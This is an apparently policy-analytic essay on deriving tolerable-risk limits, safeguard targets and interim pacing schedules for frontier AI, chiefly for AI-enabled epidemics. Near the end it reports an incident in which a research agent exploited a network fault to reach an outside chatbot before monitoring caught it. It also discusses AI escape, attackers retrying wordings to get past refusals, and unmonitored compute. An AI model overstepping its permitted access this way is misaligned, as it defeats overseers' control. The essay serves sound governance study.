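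Even 53 per cent is too low a bound, because it counts all four years equally. The models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026, so their record is little evidence of the later models' risk. If only the most recent year is relevant, the bound is 95 per cent.

If a company with millions of users counts each of them as a separate trial, it lowers the upper bound on each user's risk but not the bound on society's. Suppose a million people use a model for a year and none of them causes an epidemic. The upper bound for each user is then about 3 in a million, which across a million users still allows an average of about three epidemics a year.

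The formula also assumes that people would notice the event and know that AI contributed to it. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be obvious, but AI's part in it might not be. If investigators would detect a harm and trace it to AI only half the time, a bound of 53 per cent on detected events would be consistent with a true risk of 100 per cent, so four years without a detected event would not rule out any level of risk.

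A toxicologist who doubts a result from ten rats can repeat the experiment with fifty, but nobody can add years to the history of AI to get more evidence. Subtracting more points from the starting model's score would not show that the model was harmless.

### Precaution without a number

If an agency can't derive a limit from the evidence, it could invoke the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

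The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. Releasing a powerful model might help someone make a virus, while withholding it might delay a vaccine. The opposite complaint is that a principle without a number lets officials justify whatever they like. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, and reported that interpretations differ mainly over how much uncertainty should prompt action.

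Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) replied that the principle need not be absolute if its users specify how much evidence triggers it. Users could also add a de minimis rule, which disregards very small risks. This rule helps little with AI-enabled epidemics, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability it requires. Specifying the evidence needed is more useful, and international law already has examples of this.

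*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies this body of law to AI. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" from seabed mining. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have let governments rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A court can also find a breach without a numerical limit. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania for failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and inform the public.

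A trial in which a model clearly helped novices to grow a virus would probably count as a plausible indication, but a fictional film about dangerous robots would not. Officials would have to judge the cases in between. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. This claim is contested, partly because lawyers disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to.

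Once the precautionary principle applies in the European Union, measures must also be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as science develops. These conditions would make it hard to ban all frontier models because of one worrying test, or to restrict one company's model and ignore an equally capable rival. Examining costs and benefits will be difficult because many effects of frontier AI are hard to quantify, and Ziosi and colleagues list how to weigh competing aims in such cases as an open problem.

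The burden of proof is less settled. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not in itself reverse it. But a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless. Druzin and colleagues favour the same rule for AI developers, who know most about their models. Applied strictly, the rule would stop every release, because no developer can prove that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. Developers would therefore have to meet a lower standard, such as a convincing safety case.

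The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that governments should postpone regulating AI until they know more, because its benefits are certain and its existential danger is speculative. Waiting makes sense if the missing evidence will arrive soon, as it may for cyberattacks. It makes less sense for epidemics, because ten more years without one would only lower the upper bound from 53 to 19 per cent. Waiting for proof can also mean waiting for the harm itself, as Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations warned about climate change in 1991.

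Sunstein concedes much of this. According to Druzin and colleagues, he later proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators would keep a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest means of achieving it. His original objection to precaution is therefore stronger for ordinary risks than for the gravest AI risks.

British safety law offers another way to act without a limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that ordinary risk assessment breaks down if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, because the severity appears infinite. It suggests reducing such risks as far as reasonably practicable, as British employers must. Under that test, an employer can reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. No cost is grossly disproportionate to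 an infinite harm, so the test works only if regulators put a finite value on the catastrophe.

The legal replies answer the objection that the precautionary principle permits or forbids everything, since they set criteria for when officials should act and rule out some responses as excessive. But the European rule requires a measure to be proportionate to "the chosen level of protection", and neither the principle nor the evidence on AI determines what that level should be.

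## Deriving an AI limit from a stated tolerable risk

If a government states how much risk it will tolerate, analysts can work back to what AI developers must achieve, much as WHO does for acrylamide and aviation regulators do for aircraft. They need an estimate of the risk, which for epidemics comes mostly from expert opinion, but they don't have to find the lowest level of capability that causes harm or a model that is harmless. The tolerable levels for AI and the costs in the examples below are illustrative.

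### From a tolerable risk to a safeguard

The calculation needs three estimates: the yearly probability of the harm without AI (the baseline), the factor by which AI without safeguards would multiply that probability, and the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards.

added yearly risk = baseline × (multiplier from AI − 1) × share of misuse that safeguards let through

Subtracting 1 leaves out the risk that would exist anyway, so the result is a marginal risk in percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms like this, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

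The Forecasting Research Institute's survey supplies the first two estimates. Its median forecast for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent with AI that matches top virologists. The multiplier is therefore 5, and AI without safeguards adds:

0.3% × (5 − 1) × 1 = 1.2 percentage points

Suppose a government tolerates an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual risk, or one more such epidemic every 1,000 years on average. Safeguards may then let through about 8 per cent of misuse (0.1 ÷ 1.2) and must stop the other 92 per cent.

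The experts thought that safeguards could come close to this. For AI that helps non-experts to make influenza, they forecast a risk of 1.25 per cent without safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them, which implies that safeguards would remove 89 per cent of AI's contribution. The same reduction would leave 0.13 of the 1.2 points, slightly over the limit. But these safeguards included DNA screening, which no AI developer controls, and a rule that frontier models must not be downloadable. The developer of a downloadable model would have to rely almost entirely on defences such as DNA screening.

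The target is to stop 92 per cent of attackers, and a model that refuses 92 per cent of requests would not meet it. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten wordings of a request would get past that model 57 per cent of the time. To stop 92 per cent of such attackers, the model would have to refuse 99.2 per cent of their requests.

The requirement also depends on the baseline. The middle half of forecasts in the later survey by Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. With the same multiplier of 5 and the same limit of 0.1 points, the two ends lead to very different conclusions:

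| Baseline | Added risk without safeguards | Share of misuse that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.02 points | None |
| 0.3% | 1.2 points | 92% |
| 1% | 4 points | 97.5% |

The multiplier is doubtful too, because this second panel's median was no higher, although a model had passed the virology test by then. Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused. Safeguards against misuse do not prevent accidents, so the formula is correct only if all the risk AI adds comes from misuse.

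### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

The second survey has the figures to try deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Its median forecast of the yearly risk rose by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novices who could complete the core laboratory tasks with AI. An allowance of 0.1 points therefore corresponds to:

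0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 more novices in every 100

About 5 per cent of participants succeeded with AI in the 2025 trial, so the capability threshold would be a model with which 10 per cent succeed. A developer could release a model below that threshold without safeguards and stay within the limit.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how novices would do with AI if the trial were repeated. After seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster expected 7 per cent to succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. On those forecasts, models would cross the threshold shortly before 2030, but it could easily happen sooner, as it did with the virology test.

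Testers might also fail to detect that the success rate has crossed the threshold of 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent, a trial would need about 430 novices in each group, more than five times as many as in 2025. The slope of 0.02 summarises forecasters' opinions, so the threshold is only as reliable as their understanding of how laboratory skill leads to epidemics.

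### Dividing the allowance

The limit of 0.1 points has to cover every developer. A government could give five developers 0.02 points each, much as WHO allots only part of a tolerable intake to water. It could also hold back a fifth of the total for models it doesn't know about, which would leave each developer 0.016 points.

Dividing the intake works for antimony because the amounts from food and water add up in the body. AI models are closer to substitutes. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and four of them stop 99 per cent of attackers while the fifth stops 70 per cent. On average, the five let through 6.8 per cent of attackers, within the 8 per cent allowed. But attackers will choose the fifth model, and the added risk will be 0.36 points, more than three times the limit.

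A common minimum standard would work better than separate allowances. If the same trick works on every model or on none, each company has to stop 92 per cent of attackers. If attackers can try all five models, with an independent chance of success on each, every company has to stop 98.3 per cent for 92 per cent to be stopped overall. With ten companies, that rises to 99.1 per cent. The standard would therefore have to become stricter as more companies reached the frontier, even if no model became more capable.

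Governments may also need to divide an allowance among different dangers. American regulators once set limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total barely changed, but a launch with hardly any toxic gas could now involve more danger from debris. If a government divided 0.1 points equally among epidemics, cyberattacks and loss of control of AI, each would get 0.033 points, and safeguards against epidemics would have to stop 97 per cent of misuse.

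The period a limit covers also matters, because an extra 0.1 points a year adds up to about 1 point over a decade. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month limit may suit companies' yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. An assessment that looked only 12 months ahead would miss an attack that began with this year's model and succeeded three years later.

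### One risk, four verdicts

Whether 1.2 percentage points is too much depends on the measure of risk. A 1.2 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to an average of 1,200 deaths a year. Spread over 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk of 1.5 in 10 million for each person, well below the 1 in a million that HSE considers broadly acceptable.

WHO's target for drinking water leads to a different result. If each death means the loss of 30 years of healthy life, the burden is 4.5 millionths of a DALY per person per year, more than four times the target of one millionth.

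HSE's criterion for societal risk is far stricter, at 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people. An epidemic that kills 100,000 is 2,000 times as deadly, so if the permitted probability falls in proportion, the limit is 1 in 10 million a year. The risk from AI without safeguards would be 120,000 times that limit.

The Dutch nuclear industry has an even stricter rule for large accidents. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people must be at most 1 in 100,000, divided by *N*², so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. For 100,000 deaths, *N* is 10,000 and the maximum yearly probability is 1 in 10 trillion.

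| Measure | Highest yearly probability for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Share of misuse that safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million | 8% | All |
| One millionth of a DALY per person | 0.27% | 22% |
| HSE's societal criterion, extended in proportion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 120,000 |
| Dutch societal rule | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 120 billion |

The individual limit is the least suitable of these for a global catastrophe. It would permit an epidemic of this size every 12 or 13 years, as well as a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone alive. Regulators designed such limits for hazards with a known group of neighbours. If everyone knew the epidemic would strike one particular city of 10 million people, each resident's yearly risk would be 1.2 in 10,000, above HSE's upper limit for the public. The number of deaths is the same in both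 cases, and the risk looks small only because nobody knows where the epidemic would start.

HSE considers more than the average risk. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, which is within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because unscrupulous landlords were putting tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks.

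The societal criteria also have weaknesses. HSE designed its criterion for major industrial installations, and nobody has shown that it can be extended to an event 2,000 times as deadly. Even without any contribution from AI, the experts' baseline of 0.3 per cent is 30,000 times the extended criterion. A government that applied it would demand far more of AI companies than it has itself achieved against existing terrorists and laboratory accidents. HSE also does not treat societal limits as strictly binding. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards, states a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk and asks operators to take low-cost measures voluntarily.

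Copying a societal limit from another industry would leave most of the choice open, because existing limits differ widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

Whether the risk is broadly acceptable also depends on how deadly the epidemic would be. Righetti allows for a typical toll of 2.5 million deaths and estimates that AI coaching in laboratory work and planning would cause about 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. That is an individual risk of 1.5 in a million, which is too high to be broadly acceptable. The median estimates from the experts and forecasters who reviewed the work imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, which is low enough to be broadly acceptable.

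For AI, individual limits make the most sense for frequent harms to identifiable groups, such as patients who receive bad medical advice. An agency concerned about epidemics would also need a societal limit, and should apply the stricter of the two.

### When experts disagree about the probability

So far the calculations have mostly used medians, which conceal how much experts disagree. Righetti's central estimate is that AI coaching would add about 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of an epidemic, with a 90 per cent range from 0.1 to 10. For a limit of 0.1 points, the choice of figure from that range determines the safeguards:

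| Figure compared with the limit | Added risk | Share of misuse that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.1 points | None |
| Median | 1 point | 90% |
| Mean | 2.7 points | 96% |
| Upper bound | 10 points | 99% |

The mean is higher than the median because a few very high possible values pull it up. The figure of 2.7 is based on the assumption that the estimates follow a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical when plotted in powers of ten.

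An agency that wants to minimise average deaths should use the mean. The upper bound is more cautious, as with the benchmark dose, but an upper bound based only on AI's clean record would rule out almost anything. Koessler and colleagues favour a margin of safety that grows with the severity and irreversibility of the harm, which supports using a figure above the median for epidemics.

The range also widens as estimates move from what people can do to how many will die. In Righetti's survey, the reviewers' range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people able to make a virus, a factor of 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for the expected deaths. A limit on deaths is closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to check.

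Safeguards cost money, so an agency may want to compare their cost with the loss they prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 billion a year and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. A strict limit would require the safeguard and a loose one would not. Experts put the yearly probability of the catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The safeguard pays for itself if the probability is above:

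$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.2%

That lies inside the experts' range, so the answer depends on the decision rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Preferred limit |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two extremes | 0.03% × $10 trillion = $3 billion | Loose |
| Arithmetic mean of the two extremes | 0.5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion | Strict |
| Upper bound | 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion | Strict |
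| Minimax regret | Largest regret is $80 billion if loose, $20 billion if strict | Strict |

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two probabilities, is their midpoint in powers of ten. It prevents one alarming estimate from dominating the result, which is useful if extreme answers are usually careless. But if an agency believes that each expert is equally likely to be right, the correct probability is the arithmetic mean. Two experts out of ten who say 1 in 100 are enough to bring the arithmetic mean up to the break-even point, even if the other eight say 1 in 100,000.

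With minimax regret, the agency doesn't have to decide which expert is right. It calculates each limit's regret, which is how much worse that limit would be than the best choice for the true probability, and picks the limit with the smaller maximum regret. If the probability is 1 in 100, the loose limit leads to an expected loss of $100 billion that the strict limit would have prevented for $20 billion, so its regret is $80 billion. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the strict limit's regret is almost the full $20 billion it costs.

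When there are only two options and one removes the whole loss at a fixed cost, minimax regret and the arithmetic mean of the extremes always agree. Both select that option if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even point, so their agreement here is not extra evidence for the strict limit. Both also depend entirely on the most extreme estimates, so an agency that uses them must decide carefully whose estimates to include.

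Analysts who use Robust Decision Making test options against many possible futures and look for better ones. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $4 billion and removes 80 per cent of the risk. The table shows each option's cost plus its remaining expected loss, in billions of dollars.

| Yearly probability | No safeguard | Partial safeguard | Full safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 20 |
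| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 4.2 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 24 | 20 |

The partial safeguard is never more than $4 billion worse than the best option, whichever expert is right. It would now also be the choice under minimax regret. An agency that required the total to stay below $22 billion in every future would still need the full safeguard. The analyst therefore has to ask decision-makers what they consider acceptable before the method can give an answer. A real analysis would also vary the size of the loss, the price of the safeguards and how well they work.

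The size of the loss can matter as much as its probability. If the catastrophe would cost more than about $63 trillion, the strict limit is the better choice even under the geometric mean. For a catastrophe that threatened most of humanity, spending $20 billion would probably be worthwhile under all four rules.

### Published proposals for a number

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose a tolerable level of risk. Regulators can look at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, copy the level used in another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most regulators have copied another industry, which may explain why an individual risk of 1 in a million appears in so many countries and industries.

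Maritime regulators are an exception. They used airline revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a scientific discovery made with a model may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

The best-known proposals for AI mostly explain how to use a tolerable risk level and leave others to choose it. Raman and colleagues, for example, want "good, not perfect" thresholds but do not explicitly draw red lines. The think tank IAPS suggested a range, but the 1.2 percentage points in the epidemic example would be 120 times even its loosest figure, 1 in 10,000 a year before safeguards.

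*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage procedure modelled on aviation. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system must meet it. Testers then make small random changes to the system's inputs, record how close it comes to a wrong answer, and use the pattern to calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. They do not need access to the model's internals.

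Very low failure rates are hard to establish by counting failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion tries, testers would need about 3 billion tries without a failure. Levy and Perl's method extrapolates from a much smaller sample by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its results were within 1 per cent of an exact calculation. But the assumption does not hold for every system or input, and an extrapolation to one in a billion depends heavily on it.

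Levy and Perl demonstrate the procedure on automatic brakes, which suit it because many of their failures are caused by random disturbances such as poor light. Their certificate does not cover deliberate attacks. A person trying to make a virus would search for the one wording that gets past the safeguards, so a low failure rate on random inputs is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop them. The two-stage procedure could still be useful for assessing misuse if testers replaced the random changes with persistent attempts by skilled people.

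### False precision and gaming

A limit of 0.1 percentage points implies a precision the estimates do not have, and a company could exploit this. Suppose its safeguards let through 15 per cent of misuse. With a baseline of 0.3 per cent and a multiplier of 5, the added risk is 0.18 points and the model fails. If the company argues for a baseline of 0.2 per cent and a multiplier of 4, the added risk falls to 0.09 points and the model passes. Both changes are well within the range of expert opinion, so a regulator could not easily show that either was dishonest.

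Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, produce their own, or require companies to use more varied and independent assessors. They could also give each step to a different assessor. One might estimate how much AI helps an attacker conceive of a biological weapon, another how much it helps acquire the agent, and others how much it helps produce, prepare and release it. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily adjust the estimate to get the model under the limit.

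Splitting the work does not remove a bias that the assessors share. If five assessors each estimate their step 20 per cent too low, the product of their estimates is 67 per cent too low. The regulator would therefore also need to choose assessors whose views differ.

HSE faced a similar objection when it published figures for nuclear risk. Many experts believed the figures were too uncertain and too hard for most people to grasp. HSE answered that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks. To be accurate, an AI company's account would have to include the range as well as the central estimate of 0.09 points.

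Setting the inputs in advance would help more. If a public authority set the tolerable risk, the baseline, the multiplier for each level of capability and the decision rule, a company could dispute only how capable its model was and how well its safeguards worked. Outside testers can measure both, at least roughly. The authority's figures might still be wrong, but the errors would be the same for every company, and the authority could correct them for all companies at once.

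Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would also limit how much depends on them. A company that exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. Companies would then gain less from a low estimate, but unless the regulator can veto the release, a company could exceed the limit and release the model anyway.

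## Interim targets for AI

WHO's interim targets are steps for reducing pollution that already exists, so a government can defend a PM2.5 limit of 35 µg/m³ as a concession to a bad starting point. It could not defend interim limits on AI capability in the same way. Capability rises every year, so successive limits would rise too, and each would allow a more dangerous model than the one before.

Two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a ladder of this kind on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before passing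 each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity also has no known relationship to deaths or financial losses. For interim targets to work for AI as they do for air quality, the steps have to apply to the risk or the safeguards.

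### What could come in stages

| What changes at each step | What assessors measure | Who could verify it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ceiling on residual risk falls | Estimated probability of harm after safeguards | Independent risk assessors | Estimates vary so much that a company can find one that passes |
| The standard of proof before release rises | Strength of the developer's evidence and argument | Outside reviewers with access to models and staff | Reviewers accept a weak case under pressure |
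| Safeguards increase with capability | Test results, and whether each safeguard is in place | Testing institutes and security auditors | Tests miss an ability, or a safeguard doesn't work |

A falling ceiling on residual risk is the closest of these to WHO's interim targets. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggest that outside assessors could enforce a maximum, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They consider this the ideal form of regulation if done well, but warn that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse it. Their example is also very loose, because a risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to 11 per cent in a year and 45 per cent in five years.

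An agency that wanted to raise the standard of proof could ask for structured documents this year, outside review next year and a full safety case after that. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Companies would be under great pressure to continue, so reviewers would probably approve weak cases. A rule that only blocks releases also wouldn't stop thieves from stealing a company's methods before a release. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks.

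Safeguards tied to capability are the easiest to check, because an auditor can see whether a company has installed them. OpenAI announced in September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. But checking that a safeguard is installed doesn't measure how much misuse it prevents. Two companies could install the same type of filter, and one could let through ten times as much misuse as the other.

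In all three cases, outsiders need access to the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Who pays the outsiders also matters. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities got top grades.

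### A schedule with numbers

The epidemic example shows what a falling ceiling would require. The unmitigated hazard, the risk AI would add without safeguards, was 1.2 percentage points a year, and safeguards that let through 8 per cent of misuse cut the added risk to about 0.1. Suppose the unmitigated hazard doubles every year. The risks in the table are in percentage points a year.

| Year | Unmitigated hazard | Residual risk if safeguards still let through 8% | Share let through to hold residual risk steady | Share let through to halve residual risk yearly | Residual risk if it halves |
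|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.096 | 8% | 8% | 0.096 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.192 | 4% | 2% | 0.048 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.384 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.024 |

The rule behind the last two share columns is:

next year's share = this year's share × (desired change in residual risk ÷ growth in hazard)

If risk before safeguards doubles each year, a company has to halve the share that gets past its safeguards each year (1 ÷ 2) to hold residual risk steady. To halve residual risk each year, it has to cut that share to a quarter of the previous year's level (½ ÷ 2).

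The stricter schedule is worth the effort because the risk accumulates each year. At a steady 0.096 percentage points a year, the chance of at least one AI-enabled epidemic over a century is about 9 per cent. If the residual risk halves every year, the cumulative risk never exceeds 0.19 percentage points.

Checking compliance also becomes harder as the targets tighten. To be 95 per cent confident that safeguards let through no more than 8 per cent of attackers, testers would need to see 36 skilled attackers try and all fail. They would need 149 for a limit of 2 per cent and 598 for a limit of 0.5 per cent. The number of attackers needed would roughly quadruple each year as the limit fell to a quarter of its previous level.

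Nobody has measured how quickly the hazard grows, and forecasts differ. The forecasters who predicted how novices would do in the laboratory expected success with AI to rise only slowly until 2030. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

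If faster progress made the hazard double every six months, it would be 1.2, 4.8 and 19.2 points in the three years. Safeguards that let through 8, 2 and 0.5 per cent of it would then leave 0.096 points every year, so a schedule designed to halve the risk would only hold it steady. China could safely put dates on its air quality limits because the harm from a microgram of particles doesn't change from year to year. An AI agency would do better to tighten the requirement whenever tests show that the hazard has grown, and to use dates only as a backstop.

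### Steps that companies already take

The capability thresholds in company frameworks already work as stages, since a model that crosses one needs more safeguards. OpenAI adds stages within each model's life by reviewing the model's safety before staff use it and again before public release.

The protections differ at each stage, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model's training to make it behave well. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on filters, monitoring and the model's behaviour. After public release, OpenAI also investigates users who may be misusing the model.

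These stages let a company discover a failure while fewer people are exposed to it. On 20 September, a research agent exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. The incident is evidence for using stages, and against relying on any single protection within them. The reviews widen access to a model step by step, but they do not require the next model to be less risky than the last.

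Anthropic has instead delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

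In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods are based on a wait that applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
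| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The six-week delay gains so little time because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their result does not independently confirm the earlier estimate, because any error in the model would affect both. Both gains are far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower progress could provide.

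The number of days is a poor measure of what the pretraining delay achieved, however, because Anthropic meant to use the time to improve its safeguards. If the company halved the share of misuse or theft that gets through, the delay would be worth far more than three days. Outsiders would need measurements of that share from before and after the delay to know whether it fell.

Unlike WHO's ladder, none of these practices has a numerical final goal. OpenAI's reviews end with public release. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but doesn't say how small. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are meant to keep people in control, but that goal has no number either. An official in a Chinese city with 33 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air knows that the city is 28 above WHO's guideline value, but nobody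 can say how far an AI company is from "very small".

### When there is no later step

A city that spends ten years at one interim target can still benefit from the next, but a large enough AI catastrophe may leave nobody alive to benefit from a stricter target. Halving the ceiling every year puts at least half of the total risk in the first year, when the target is loosest. If the ceiling started at Lifland and colleagues' example of 1 per cent existential risk a month, this schedule would still leave a total risk of about 21 per cent. An interim target for catastrophic risk therefore has to be tolerable in its own right, even if a stricter one is due to follow.

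A company cannot recall a model's weights, the files needed to run it, once they are published. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in the first year of the schedule. In the third year, the ceiling is 0.024 points, but that model could still add 1.2 points without outside defences. To meet the ceiling, defences such as DNA screening would have to stop 98 per cent of its misuse. The company cannot count on tightening the safeguards later, so a model has to meet the strictest planned target on the day its weights become public. Theft has the same effect, which is a good reason to improve security before training a more capable model.

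Rivals may also stay at the loosest interim target. If one company reaches 0.5 per cent in the third year and an equally capable rival still lets through 8 per cent, attackers will use the rival's model, and the added risk will be about 0.38 points whatever the careful company does. A careful company acting alone can do more about loss of control, because it at least makes its own models less likely to escape.

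*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand AI company employees, says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

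In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down without losing the race to China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. But a Chinese model with weak safeguards could help an attacker even if China never caught up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

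### The case for interim targets

Despite these limits, without an interim target there may be no target at all. If Westover is right that nobody can write a convincing safety case today, regulators who demanded one would have to either stop development or approve cases they did not believe. WHO faced a milder version of this problem when it gave heavily polluted countries no target they could work towards. A company can act on a requirement to let through no more than 2 per cent of misuse next year, and outsiders can test whether it has complied.

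Early steps also build the institutions that later ones need. China could tighten its limits partly because it already had monitors in every large city. Lifland considers even Anthropic's 14-day wait useful as practice. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. Without these checks, a company could evade a waiting period by running the forbidden research on computers that nobody monitors.

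Interim targets like WHO's would also suit computing power, because capability research takes a large share of it and that share can be reduced. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research. It proposes a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027, which it roughly estimates would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A government could approach that cap in steps, such as 45 and then 30 per cent. But a cap on the share would allow more capability research as companies' computing power grew. If a company's total doubled every year, then after about two years 15 per cent of it would be as much as the original 64 per cent. Westover suggests avoiding this by fixing the limit as a percentage of what companies used at the end of 2026.

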